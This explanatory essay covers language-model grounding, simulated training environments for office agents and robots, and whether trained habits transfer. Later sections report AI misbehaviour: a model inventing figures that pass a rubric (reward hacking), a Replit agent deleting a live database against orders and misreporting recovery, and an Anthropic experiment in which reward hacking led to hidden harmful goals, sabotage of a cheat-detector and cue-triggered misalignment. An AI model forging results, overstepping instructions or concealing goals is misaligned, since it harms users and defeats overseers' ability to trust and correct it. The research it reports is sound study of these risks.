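Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a representation is linked to a thing in the world if it carries information about that thing and some process selected it for doing so. Tree rings carry information about past rainfall, but that is not their function, whereas a rain gauge exists because it measures rain. They argue that a language model can gain states with such a function when people rate its answers and training favours the better ones. A model could therefore meet both conditions without a camera or a body. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that the link to things in the world is what matters, but thinks the problem remains unsolved.

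Human ratings seem to tie a model's words to the world only weakly, because people also reward answers that merely sound true. A checker that runs the model's code ties them more closely. If a model can earn its reward only by tracking which files exist, training strengthens whatever internal state tracks them, and it does so because those files actually exist. On this account, what a model's words refer to may depend more on the environments where it later trains than on its pretraining text.

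### A board inside a network

Experiments can test Bender and Koller's remaining premise, that form contains too little information for a learner to work out what lies behind it. In the classic experiment, from 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any line of their opponent's discs that they trap between two of their own.

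The model, Othello-GPT, received only lists of moves. Each move was one of 60 symbols, and nothing in the data indicated that the symbols stood for squares on a board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the next move it ranked most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To check that it had not memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without the games that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible. That copy also made almost no illegal moves in the games left out of its training.

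Li and colleagues used a probe, a small separate program for reading a particular fact from a network's internal numbers, to test whether the model kept track of the board. After each move, they recorded the 512 numbers in one layer of the network, along with the true position. They trained the probe to predict from these numbers whether each square was black, white or empty. On new games, it misclassified about 1.7% of squares.

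A probe can work out some things for itself, so the researchers also trained one on an untrained copy of the network. That probe was wrong about 26% of squares. A simpler kind of probe, which can only take a weighted sum of the network's internal values, was wrong about 20% of the time even on the trained network. In 2023 Neel Nanda found that the simple kind worked well when he trained it to tell whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, because the network had organised the board by player rather than by colour.

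A successful probe shows only that the information is present. To test whether the model used it, Li and colleagues adjusted the network's internal numbers until the probe's output showed a board with one disc flipped, then let the model predict the legal moves. Its predictions matched the altered board with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when the numbers were left unchanged, which suggests that the model used its internal board to predict moves. This worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

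Othello-GPT had therefore recovered, from form alone, something it had never observed. Othello is an unusually favourable case, though, because a list of moves determines exactly where every disc is, and no description of a kitchen is that complete. The model also had no way to tell a real Othello board from a chessboard, which is the sort of limitation Bender and Koller had in mind.

### Orbits without gravity

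Piantadosi and Hill's comparison with the Moon suggests a harder test, and Keyon Vafa and colleagues ran one very close to it in 2025. They trained a network on 10 million sequences of positions from simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict the planets' next positions almost perfectly.

Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' paths too, without knowing what caused them. Isaac Newton's law of gravity explains those paths and also applies to tides and falling apples. To see whether their network had learned anything like Newton's law, Vafa and colleagues trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet. A network that had already learned the mechanics should need few examples, but theirs did badly. When the researchers searched for a formula to describe its predictions, they got one that was complicated and physically meaningless, and the formula changed when they used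 a different sample of solar systems.

They also gave three general language models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, some positions and a few of the forces, and asked for the remaining forces. Models like these can state Newton's law in words, since it appears many times in their training text, but these three failed to apply it to the numbers they were given. Newer models may do better.

Vafa and colleagues used the same method on networks trained on Othello. When a network got the board wrong, the incorrect board often had the same legal next moves as the real one. The network represented the information needed to predict the next move more reliably than the rest of the board. This doesn't contradict Li and colleagues' result, but it suggests that the internal board is a by-product of prediction and is only as accurate as prediction requires.

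The failure with orbits seems to have come from the training method, not the data. In 2026 Ziming Liu and three colleagues reported that a similar network did much better when they added noise to its inputs and had it predict positions as continuous numbers instead of choosing from a list of separate symbols. It learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of forces. With only the last few points, it had to compute how the motion was changing instead of extending the curve of the whole path.

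Bender and Koller's premise therefore looks too strong as a general claim about patterns and what produces them. A record can contain enough information to reveal a hidden mechanism, but a model that predicts well may not have found it. The theorem on world models does not remove this doubt, because an agent has a world model in its sense if the agent can predict what will happen next, and the first orbit network could do that without anything like Newton's law.

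### Comparing human and machine concepts

Games and orbits are much simpler than the subject matter of ordinary text. In a 2025 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Qihui Xu and colleagues compared a wide range of human and machine concepts. They used two existing surveys, in which 829 and about 3,500 people had rated words. Some ratings covered feelings and general qualities, such as how pleasant or exciting the thing named by a word is. Others covered how strongly people experience it through each sense, or through actions with the hands, feet, mouth or another part of the body. A rose would score highly for sight and smell, and a football for the feet.

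The researchers asked language models from OpenAI and Google the same questions about 4,442 words. The models' answers were closest to people's on questions unrelated to the senses or movement, less close on the senses, and least close on bodily actions. Models also trained on images came closer to people's answers than text-only models did, particularly on features related to sight.

That last comparison does not isolate the effect of images, because the models with images were also newer and differed in other ways. But a general improvement would probably have raised agreement on every question, and the gains were mostly on questions about sight, which suggests that the images helped. The survey may partly explain the poor results for bodily actions. Few words have much to do with the feet or the torso, and when most ratings are close to zero, small differences can make agreement look poor.

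Another comparison suggests that text can teach models more about the senses. In 2024 Raja Marjieh and colleagues asked OpenAI's models how similar various pairs of colours, sounds and tastes were. The models received only written descriptions, such as a colour's numerical code. Their answers reproduced the colour wheel, in which red shades into orange, then yellow, and eventually back to red. They also reproduced the similarity between musical notes an octave apart. Agreement with human judgements was weaker for taste and for timbre, the quality that makes a flute sound different from a violin. GPT-4, which had also learned from images, showed no special advantage on colour, so the benefit of images seems to depend on what researchers ask.

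The two sets of results are compatible. People have written a great deal about which colours resemble each other, and Piantadosi and Hill would expect text to convey relations such as similarity. They also report evidence that text-trained models needed only a few examples linking words to real colours or directions before they could match the rest of what they had learned to the world. Harnad's 1% may be enough, at least for knowledge with a clear structure.

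Adding images does not give a model everything that a sighted person gets from looking. In January 2026 researchers released BabyVision, a set of 388 visual puzzles that need very little language. The best model they tested, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, which was worse than six-year-olds and well below the adult score of 94.1%. Later models may well have improved, but the result shows that a model could be strong on difficult written questions while lacking visual skills that children have before they can read well.

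### What people born blind know about colour

A person born blind learns about colour mainly from other people's words, much as a text-trained model does. The philosopher John Locke thought that such a person might learn facts about colours but could never have a proper idea of one. Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and their colleagues at Johns Hopkins University have studied what blind adults know about colour.

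In a 2019 study, researchers asked 20 adults who were born blind and two groups of sighted adults what animals look like. Participants ranked the animals by size and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted groups largely agreed on everything except colour.

Blind people's difficulty with colour is odd if they learn about appearance by remembering descriptions, because sighted people found colour the easiest feature to put into words. The pattern of answers suggested that blind people relied more on inference. Someone who knows that bats are mammals and can fly can work out that they have fur and are shaped rather like birds. But knowing what kind of animal something is helps much less with working out its colour.

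A second study, in 2021, compared how blind and sighted people reason about colour. Blind participants were less likely to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But both groups thought that two bananas or two stop signs would probably be the same colour, while two cars might well differ. They gave similar reasons, saying that a fruit's colour comes from its nature, a stop sign's colour has a purpose, and a car can be any colour its buyer likes. Both groups also made similar judgements about objects the researchers had invented.

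So Locke was partly wrong. The blind participants had learned from language how colour works, and had learned this more reliably than the colours of particular things. Other research by Bedny's group similarly found that blind adults understand the difference between peeking and staring, or sparkling and glowing, much as sighted adults do.

These participants had far more to work with than a language model has in pretraining, because they had held bananas, crossed roads and talked with people who could answer their questions. Bender and Koller stress how much such experience matters for children, citing Dutch children who chose to watch German television but did not learn German from it, and babies who learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds from a live speaker but not from a recording. The blind participants therefore show what language can add for a person who already knows the world in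 other ways, but not what it could teach someone with no other experience.

### What people leave out of text

Colour is hard to learn from text partly because people seldom write down what everyone can see. Somebody might mention a green banana, but few people bother to say that a banana is yellow. Cory Paik and colleagues measured the effect in 2021, using people's judgements about the colours of 521 common objects. Language models of the time matched the misleading mixture of colours in text better than the colours people reported. Models also trained on images did better.

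More text can overcome some of this. Today's models can give the colour of a banana because someone has written it down. But more text helps less with things that people rarely describe, such as how a jar lid feels just before it comes loose.

Text seems to convey categories, explanations, and how things resemble or differ from each other very well. These are relations, and people write about them constantly. Text can also convey the rules of a hidden system if the record is complete enough, although a model may find a shortcut and never learn them. It conveys particular facts about appearance less reliably, and people sometimes write least about the most obvious facts.

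Physical skill is probably the hardest kind of knowledge to convey in text. A cook who has memorized the instruction to knead dough until it is smooth still has to learn how hard to push by handling the dough. A robot also has to learn this through practice, and most of its practice takes place in simulators, where a programmer has decided how the dough responds to pressure.

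## How do simulated training worlds differ from the real one, and how much skill is lost in the move?

Anyone who simulates dough or an office has to leave out most of its properties. According to the transfer claim, what a system learns in such a simulation may not work in the real world. That depends on whether the skill relies on something the designers left out.

Developers accept this risk because training in the real world is usually worse. Li and colleagues point out that real practice is expensive, can do harm and may expose private data, and that nobody can rerun the same events to see the result of a different action. For example, an agent that learns to pay invoices by trial and error will make many wrong payments before it learns.

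### The parts of a simulated office

Some simulated offices now represent whole companies. WOWO's *AI Companies Are Creating Fictional Workplaces*, a radio station's summary of an article in The Atlantic, describes Cirrus Sleep, a fictional pillow maker. Turing, a company that supplies AI developers with training data and environments, invented it. The imaginary staff have salaries, private lives and performance reviews. They burn out and rarely take time off.

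An environment like this has four parts: a starting state, a task, tools and a checker. *Introducing CEO Bench* (Weichsel, 2026) describes the starting state of Cirrus Sleep, which consists of more than 1,100 files from the company's first financial year, including accounts, contracts, payroll, board papers and a year of Slack messages. Most of the records are consistent, so the payroll matches the staff list and the accounts match the bank statements. Some inconsistencies were included deliberately because real companies' records have them too.

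People who have worked in finance and operations wrote more than 500 tasks for this company. In each task, an agent receives an instruction and some of the files, and must produce something a manager could use, such as a forecast or a reconciled set of accounts.

An agent's tools are the programs it uses to read and change things. Turing sells working replicas of Salesforce, Zendesk and other business software. Turing's *SDLC Benchmark & RL* describes a separate environment for software projects, where the agent gets imitation mail, chat, calendar and spreadsheet programs. These do the same jobs as commercial products but use different commands, which the agent has to look up. Turing argues that the exact commands don't matter, because an agent that learns to check a spreadsheet against an email thread can do so in any vendor's software. That is plausible, but Turing reports no test of it.

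The checker measures how well the agent did. For Cirrus Sleep, it is a rubric that lists criteria and their expected values, which a grader who has never seen the company can apply. Other checkers also assess the agent's conduct. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the start-up Plato checks whether an agent followed the rules of the job as well as whether it got the right result.

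### One task, from the files to the reward

Cirrus Sleep's sales appear both in its accounts and in a list of orders exported from its online shop. The totals differ, and an approved schedule of adjustments explains the difference month by month. One task involves reconciling such an adjustment.

Suppose the orders for March total $412,000 and the accounts show $400,000. The agent notices the gap, searches the files and finds the schedule, which lists an adjustment of −$12,000 for March. A good report gives this figure and its source, and explains that the adjustment exists only for the month as a whole, so nobody can say how much of it belongs to any particular order.

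Weichsel reports that one leading model divided such an adjustment among individual orders anyway and made up plausible reference numbers for the amounts. If there were 300 orders, it might have taken $40 off each. The total would still be $12,000, so a checker that looked only at totals would accept the report.

Weichsel does not give a formula for turning the rubric into a reward, but Turing publishes one for its software-project environment. Core checks test whether the work is correct, secondary checks test its polish, and a discovery score measures how much of the relevant material the agent found. Each counts as a fraction between 0 and 1:

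Blend = 0.7 × core + 0.1 × secondary + 0.2 × discovery

An agent receives the blend as its reward if it passes every core check, and 0.3 times the blend if it fails any of them.

Suppose this formula scored the pillow accounts using five core checks, including one that requires a genuine source for every figure, and four secondary checks, including one that rewards a detailed breakdown. Both agents find 80% of the relevant material. The honest report passes all five core checks and fails only the secondary check for detail, so it earns 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.8, or about 0.94. The report with invented figures passes the check for detail but fails the one for sources. Its blend is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.16 = 0.82, and its reward is 0.3 × 0.82, or about 0.25.

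| | Reward with the check on sources | Reward without it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest report | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Report with invented figures | 0.25 | 0.96 |

If the designer forgot the check on sources, training would slightly favour the invented figures. An agent that learned to produce them would be reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the intended task. In an office environment, omitting one line of the rubric can therefore train an agent to forge figures instead of doing the bookkeeping.

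Weichsel ran six models once on each of 40 tasks. The best, GPT-5.6 Terra, averaged 41.3 out of 100, and 96 of the 240 runs scored below 25. Turing sells these environments, so it benefits from showing that models still need practice. One run per task is also a small sample. The errors are more informative than the averages. For example, one of the other models had no monthly customer figures, so it made up a smooth series that added up to the correct annual total.

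Real records do not remove the problem. *CompanyBench* (Ma, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes another Turing environment, which contains five years of data from a real financial technology firm, including 148 million database rows. On 64 hard tasks, GPT-5.5 passed every required check in 44.4% of its attempts. This figure is not comparable with the 41.3 at Cirrus Sleep, because the tasks and models differ and only the Cirrus Sleep score includes partial credit. To measure what an invented company leaves out, researchers would have to train one agent in an invented firm and another in a real one, then test both in a third firm.

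### Code that passes the tests

Programming is the best area for measuring how much automatic checks differ from human judgment. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks from real open-source projects. In each task, an agent receives a description of a problem and changes the code, and automatic tests check whether the change works. In a real project, the maintainers also have to approve a change before it goes into the shared code.

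METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, published a comparison in March 2026. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents, without relying on the benchmark's verdict. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Some broke other parts of the program or did not properly fix the problem, while others worked but did not meet the project's coding standards.

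Maintainers can also be inconsistent. They approved only about two-thirds of the human-written changes they reviewed, although the projects had already accepted all of them. METR adjusted for this and still found that the agents' success rate was about 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the work than when tests did. This shows how much the choice of checker matters, because the code and the problems were real and only the method of judging them changed. The result is not a fixed limit on what agents can do, since the agents used models from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to criticism.

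An earlier, smaller METR study gave a starker result. In 2025 an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the maintainers' own tests on 38% of them. None of the passing changes METR reviewed was ready to merge as is. Most lacked adequate documentation or tests of their own, and automatic tests of a program's behaviour don't detect those omissions.

Tests can also be too strict and reject correct work. Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy* reports that OpenAI audited part of SWE-bench Verified and found serious faults in the tests or task descriptions of 59.4% of the problems it examined. OpenAI had chosen problems that models often failed, so the figure for the whole set is probably lower. In training, an overly strict test penalises an agent for a sound solution and pushes it towards guessing what the test's author had in mind.

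### Customers who give their order number straight away

A customer-service agent needs customers to practise on, but real ones are slow, expensive and unlikely to tolerate thousands of failed attempts. In τ-bench, a popular set of tests, a language model plays the customer. It receives instructions the agent can't see, such as to return one item and exchange another, and talks to the agent, which can look up and change orders or flight bookings.

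*Lost in Simulation* (2026) explains how the checker for this test works. At the end of the conversation, the shop's or airline's database must exactly match the one correct outcome, and the agent's messages must contain certain pieces of text, such as "$42.50" if the customer needed to know the amount of a refund. An agent that made the customer explain everything three times would still pass if it met both conditions.

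*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated customers with 451 people on the same 165 tasks, using the same agent. The simulated customers behaved more alike and were more cooperative. They gave more information at the start and complained less when things went wrong. These differences can change how often the agent succeeds. The simulated customers also often rated the service higher than people did.

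A real customer returning a pair of shoes might begin with "the blue ones don't fit" and not know where to find the order number. A simulated customer is more likely to give the order number, the reason and the preferred form of refund in one message. An agent that practises only with simulated customers like that has little reason to learn how to get these facts from a real customer, or what to do when the customer gets angry. The experiment compared customers rather than ways of training agents, so it doesn't measure how much skill an agent would lose this way.

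Two trials from 2025 give a rough idea of what people add. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built a simulation called Vending-Bench in which a language model runs a vending-machine business. Claude 3.5 Sonnet started with $500 and finished with about $2,200 on average, while the one person who tried it finished with $844. A few months later, Andon Labs and Anthropic put a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in charge of a small real shop in Anthropic's office, and it lost money.

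In the simulation, customers' purchases roughly followed a formula. In the real shop, the office staff talked the model into giving them discounts and persuaded it to stock metal cubes, which it sold at a loss. The two businesses differed in many other ways, so customer behavior does not explain the whole gap in performance, and later models with better tools ran the shop more profitably. But a formula can easily leave out haggling, which was one of the first things the staff tried.

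### Tasks that end and mistakes that disappear

Most simulated office tasks end when the agent submits its work. A checker scores the work, and the environment resets. A real accountant who submits a report may get questions about it the next morning, and will have to build on her own figures the following month.

In CompanyBench, models often did the analysis correctly but then stopped without posting the result to Slack or filing the required ticket in Jira, a program for tracking work. Ma and colleagues write that the models treated the numerical answer as the end of the task. Training on problems that end when the model gives an answer could produce this habit, but so could a tendency to miss parts of long instructions, and nobody has yet separated the two explanations.

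Resets have a more predictable effect on what an agent learns. Suppose an agent normally completes 80% of its tasks, then finds a shortcut that raises this to 85% but has a 1% chance of deleting the company's database on each attempt. In training, the database is restored after each attempt, so a deletion loses only that attempt's reward. The 85% already includes those failures, so the agent learns to use the shortcut. In an office without backups, the chance of losing the database within 100 tasks would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

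A designer could add a large penalty for deleting the database, but the same problem would remain for any other lasting damage that the checker did not test for, such as an email that offends an important client. A simulation could also run for a year without a reset, but the agent would get far fewer attempts from the same amount of computation, and one early mistake could spoil everything that followed.

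Real agents make mistakes of this kind. In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database even though he had told it to make no changes, then wrongly told him that he could not recover the data. This incident does not show that resets in training were to blame, since people who learned their jobs without resets have also deleted databases.

There is better evidence that resets make learning easier. In 2021 Archit Sharma and colleagues tested standard methods on simulated robot tasks with rare resets, and the methods did much worse than with frequent resets. Without a reset, a robot that knocks an object into a corner may spend a long time there learning nothing useful. These results explain why designers keep resets, but they do not measure how an agent trained with resets behaves without them. There seems to be no good estimate of how much skill office agents lose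 in that change.

### Environments that a language model makes up

A language model that acts as the environment saves designers much of the work that went into Cirrus Sleep, but it may make things up. If an agent types "open the fridge", for example, the model might put in the fridge an apple that was on the table a moment ago.

In a study released in December 2025, Yixia Li and colleagues measured how accurately language models can simulate existing text environments. They trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on records of agents acting in these environments, teaching them to predict each reply from what had come before. They then compared the predictions with the environments' actual replies. The models predicted the next state correctly more than 99% of the time in ALFWorld, a set of household chores, but only about 70% of the time in TextWorld, a collection of text adventure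 games.

An agent rarely needs every word of a reply to be right, so the researchers also tested whether plans made in the model worked in the original environment. They had an agent carry out a task in the model, then replayed its actions in the original. They divided the success rate of these replayed plans by the agent's success rate when it worked directly in the original. In ALFWorld, TextWorld and a set of science experiments, this ratio was mostly around 0.9 or higher, so the agent lost little by planning in the model.

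The result for TextWorld is better than you would expect from its 70% accuracy. If every wrong prediction ruined a plan, only about 3% of ten-step plans (0.7¹⁰) would succeed. Most of the errors must therefore have been harmless, such as a room description that left out furniture the agent did not need.

Plans transferred less well in WebShop, the simulated online shop, because a model cannot work out from general rules which products a particular shop stocks. When the researchers started each session with some real search results, the plans worked much more often. This suggests that a language model can learn how an environment behaves more easily than it can guess the specific facts in it, and that developers can supply some of those facts.

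The study tested models of environments that were themselves simulations, so it measured the skill lost between model and simulation, but not between simulation and the real world. In ALFWorld, for example, the fridge always opens and food never spoils, and a model that copied ALFWorld perfectly would share these simplifications. If a plan made in the model worked 90% as often in ALFWorld, and a plan that worked in ALFWorld worked half the time in a real kitchen, the combined figure could be as low as 45%. The study provides no evidence about how often plans that work in ALFWorld would work in a real kitchen, which is what someone buying a household robot would care about.

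### The reality gap

Roboticists have the longest experience of that second loss, which they call the reality gap. A simulated robot can get centuries of practice in a few days, but its motors respond instantly, its camera collects no dust, and every contact between objects follows an approximate formula.

One way to reduce the loss of skill is to make the simulator more accurate. Another is domain randomisation, which means training across such a wide range of physical settings that reality is likely to fall within it. In an early example from 2017, Josh Tobin and colleagues at OpenAI trained a network to locate objects in crude computer images with random colours, patterns and lighting. It could then locate real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres, although it had never seen a real photograph of them. The training images varied enough for the network to learn to ignore colour and light,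 so they did not have to look real.

In mathematical terms, the designer lists the things that can vary, such as weight, friction and delay. A particular set of values for them is called ξ, and the designer chooses a probability p(ξ) for each set. Training then looks for the policy π, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest value of

J(π) = Σ p(ξ) × V(π, ξ)

where V(π, ξ) is the total reward the policy can expect in a simulator with settings ξ. (If the settings vary continuously, an integral replaces the sum.) This has the same form as Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, except that the designer chooses the weights to reflect what the real world might be like, with no preference for simple worlds.

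The robot that drops cups because of a wrong friction setting shows how this helps. Suppose it lifts a cup weighing 3 newtons (about 300 grams) by pressing on both sides. The friction coefficient is the largest sideways force a contact can resist, divided by the force pressing the surfaces together. Each side supports half the cup's weight, so it must press with at least 1.5 newtons divided by this coefficient. The robot earns 1 point for lifting the cup and loses 0.05 points for every newton of pressing force, because squeezing wears out its motors.

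If the friction coefficient in the simulator is always 0.5, the best grip is exactly 3 newtons, which earns 1 − 0.15 = 0.85. If the real cups have a coefficient of 0.4, they need 3.75 newtons, so the robot drops them. Suppose the designer instead varies the simulated coefficient evenly between 0.3 and 0.7. The 3-newton grip then fails on half of the simulated cups, and the best policy is to squeeze with 5 newtons, which is enough to hold the most slippery cup.

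| Grip | Friction always 0.5 | Average for friction from 0.3 to 0.7 | Real cup, friction 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 newtons | 0.85 | 0.35 | −0.15 |
| 5 newtons | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The robot trained with randomised friction squeezes harder than it needs to and earns slightly less reward on every cup, but it no longer depends on the designer's guess about friction, and its training did not require the true value.

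Making the range as wide as possible would not help. If friction varied evenly from 0.1 to 0.7, a grip firm enough for every cup would take 15 newtons and score only 0.25. The best average score would come from a grip of about 7.1 newtons, which drops every cup with a coefficient below about 0.21, nearly a fifth of them. Domain randomisation maximises an average, so it may produce a policy that fails in the hardest cases. A robot with a memory can do better than any fixed grip, because it can begin gently and tighten its fingers if the cup starts to slip.

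### From a robot hand to walking robots

OpenAI applied this method to a much harder problem in 2018. A human-shaped robot hand had to turn a block in its palm to a target orientation, then to a new one, up to 50 times in a row. In the simulator, the researchers varied the block's size and weight, the friction, the strength of the motors and gravity. They also added delays, faulty sensor readings and random pushes.

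| Training and test | Median number of successful turns before a failure |
|---|---|
| Randomised simulator, tested in simulation | 50 |
| Randomised simulator, tested on the real hand | 13 |
| Simulator without randomisation, tested on the real hand | 0 |

These figures come from tests with motion-tracking cameras, with only ten trials behind each figure for the real hand, but they still show how large both effects were. Almost none of the skill transferred without randomisation, and perhaps a quarter did with it. The loss may have been larger, since the count was capped at 50 and the simulated hand might have continued. Randomisation also slowed learning. The hand needed about 100 years of simulated practice, compared with about three to reach a similar standard in a simulator that never changed.

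In 2019 the same laboratory trained the hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube. This time the simulator started with a single group of settings, and a program widened the range of each setting whenever the hand performed well at the edge of that range. After the equivalent of about 13,000 years of practice, the hand completed the hardest scrambles in 20% of attempts and easier ones in 60%. An ordinary algorithm chose which faces to turn, so the hand had learned only how to turn them. It could also keep working when the researchers put a rubber glove on it or tied two of its fingers together, neither of which it had encountered in training.

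Researchers now train robots with more computing power and usually combine randomisation with careful measurement of the real machine. Toru Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid robot with two many-fingered hands after a program had adjusted the simulator to match the robot's movements. The real robot succeeded in about 60% of attempts to grasp an object and move it to a target, 80% of attempts to lift a box with both hands, and just over half of attempts to pass an object between its hands.

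VIRAL, a project that Nvidia researchers and others described in November 2025, trained a humanoid to walk between tables, put one object down and pick up another, using only its cameras and joint sensors. The researchers randomised the simulation's lighting, materials and camera settings, but matched the simulated fingers to measurements of the real ones. The real robot repeated the cycle up to 54 times in a row.

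SimToolReal, from February 2026, trained a robot hand on many randomly generated shapes that roughly resembled tools. The hand then used real hammers, brushes and other tools it had not encountered in training, in 120 trials covering 24 tasks. According to the researchers, it did about as well as controllers trained for a single object and task.

These results are far better than dropping the block at once. But they come from the groups that developed the methods, on tasks those groups chose, and a robot that succeeds 60% of the time would be no use for putting away dishes. Many robot makers avoid part of the reality gap by training on recordings of people operating real robots, though each hour of practice takes a person an hour to record.

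### A factor that nobody varied

The cups in the friction example were all rigid and empty. A real cup may contain coffee, which sloshes to one side as the robot lifts it, and no friction coefficient makes an empty cup behave like that. If the simulator has no variable for liquid, none of the worlds ξ in the sum contains any, so how the policy would handle a full cup doesn't affect J. Training therefore doesn't favor a policy that can carry coffee over one that spills it, as long as the two do equally well with empty cups.

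Widening the existing ranges does not solve this. OpenAI's automatic method of 2019 did not solve it either, because the program set how far to vary each factor, but people had written the list of factors. Training on one kind of variation sometimes happens to prepare a robot for another. The random pushes on the block may have prepared the hand for disturbances that nobody had simulated, and something similar probably explains how it coped with the rubber glove. But a designer can't count on this for a factor she has not thought of, because she does not know which variations would prepare the robot for it.

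In 2019, Jemin Hwangbo and colleagues trained a controller for a four-legged robot in a simulator with ideal motors. The real motors contained springs and responded to commands with complicated delays, so the controller made the robot's legs shake violently, and it could not take a single step without falling. The researchers then recorded how the real motors responded and trained a small network to imitate them. Using this network in the simulator, they trained a new controller that worked immediately on the real robot and made it run faster than any earlier controller had.

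Real measurements can capture the effect of a factor that nobody has identified. In 2025 Tairan He and colleagues ran partly trained skills on a real humanoid robot, recorded where its movements differed from the simulated ones, and trained a network to make the simulator reproduce the difference. They did not need to know whether the cause was a weak motor, a loose joint or something else. But the recordings cover only what the robot did, so they contain no information about ice if it never stepped on any.

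The builders of simulated offices have the same problem. They can vary the names, dates and amounts in a company like Cirrus Sleep without limit, and they can give its customers different tempers. But if no simulated customer ever lies about whether a parcel arrived, an agent gets no practice with one who does. Stanciuc reports that Plato plans to spend part of its new funding on sending agents to do real tasks and gather experience. This is the office equivalent of recording a real motor, and it may uncover factors that the professionals who rebuilt their own jobs in simulation took for granted. It also brings back the risks that led people to build simulators, because a mistake on a real task affects a real customer.

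## Do habits and values learned in artificial settings carry over to the real world?

A skill learned in a simulator may fail to transfer to the real world, as when a robot trained in simulation spills real coffee. An agent can also carry over a habit that nobody meant to teach it. If forging figures earns more reward than honest bookkeeping in a simulated office, an agent trained there may go on to forge them in a real one. A larger worry is that learning to cheat at one kind of task could make an agent behave dishonestly, or worse, in very different tasks.

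Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment on this question in November 2025. They gave a pretrained language model extra documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a program quit early with a signal that every test had passed. They then trained it by reinforcement learning in real programming environments that Anthropic had used for its Claude models, choosing ones where they knew cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, as they expected.

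Around the time cheating became common, the model also began to misbehave in unrelated tests, in ways that training had not rewarded. It cooperated with fictional criminals. When the researchers asked about its goals, about half of its responses included private reasoning about harmful aims and how to hide them. When they asked it to help write a program for catching cheats, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

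The experiment shows that the habit can spread, but not how often it does in ordinary training, because the researchers had taught the model how to cheat and then chosen environments where it could. They also tried to repair the model with standard safety training, in which a model learns from chat conversations to prefer the answers that raters like. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that this brought misbehaviour down to zero in chat-like tests, which resembled the training, but that up to 70% of the misbehaviour remained on some tests in which the model had to act as an agent.

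In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to give harmful advice, lie or praise dictators on unrelated topics. In the original experiment, from early 2025, the narrow behaviour was writing code with hidden security flaws. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect from training on written examples of reward hacking. A model also gave some misaligned answers after training on answers that professed harmless but unusual tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, so the training examples don't have to show bad behaviour to cause the effect.

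### When the instructions allow the shortcut

Bluffing in poker doesn't make someone a liar, because the rules allow it and everyone at the table knows that. MacDiarmid and colleagues applied a similar idea when training a model, adding a line to its instructions to tell it that cheating on the tests was acceptable. The model still cheated, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. This technique is called inoculation prompting, and Anthropic has started to use it in training Claude.

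Tan and colleagues show in a simple case that the instructions used in training can affect which habits carry over. They trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters, and it picked up both habits. When they put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before each training example and removed it for the test, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model kept the Spanish and dropped the capitals.

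The proposed explanation is that the instruction makes one of the two habits, speaking Spanish, easy to predict. When a language model trains on a word, training raises that word's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model had already given it. Suppose that without the instruction, the model gives a Spanish word a probability of 0.01, so 1 − p is 0.99. With the instruction, the probability might be 0.95, so 1 − p is only 0.05. The model then has little left to learn about speaking Spanish, but the instruction doesn't make the capitals any more predictable, so the model keeps learning to use them.

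The technique's success also depends on the meaning of the instruction. To reduce how far the effects of training on insecure code spread, Tan and colleagues told the model during training that its code often contained a subtle error. A very similar instruction that didn't mention the error had no effect. In another experiment, they taught a model that an assistant called Alice always writes in capitals and one called Bob always writes in Spanish. Instructions that relied on these associations worked as an inoculation only after the model had learned them.

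The same cheating, with the same reward, had different effects depending on whether the instructions permitted it. This is fair evidence that a model learns from what an act means in its context. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that a model learns from its pretraining text to associate cheating with being a bad character, and that permission breaks this association. If they are right, much of what cheating in the training environment meant to the model came from human writing.

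Saying that a model "learns from what an act means" could still claim too much. The calculation with p requires no judgement about right and wrong, only an instruction that makes the act more predictable. It also works for writing in Spanish, which has no moral significance. A model might distinguish permitted cheating from forbidden cheating in much the same way that it distinguishes requested Spanish from unrequested Spanish.

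### Misbehaviour that waits for a reminder

Another explanation is that inoculation ties the misbehaviour to the instruction instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues tested this for inoculation and two other remedies: mixing harmless examples into the training data and training on harmless examples afterwards. Models that looked safe on the usual questions often misbehaved when something in the question resembled their training.

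| Training | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | Misaligned answers, with a reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% safe recipes | 0% when the user is bored on a road trip | 8.7% when the user is bored on a fishing trip |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% harmless chat | Under 0.4% | 25.0% when the answer must look like a piece of code |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% when the user mentions preparing a class |

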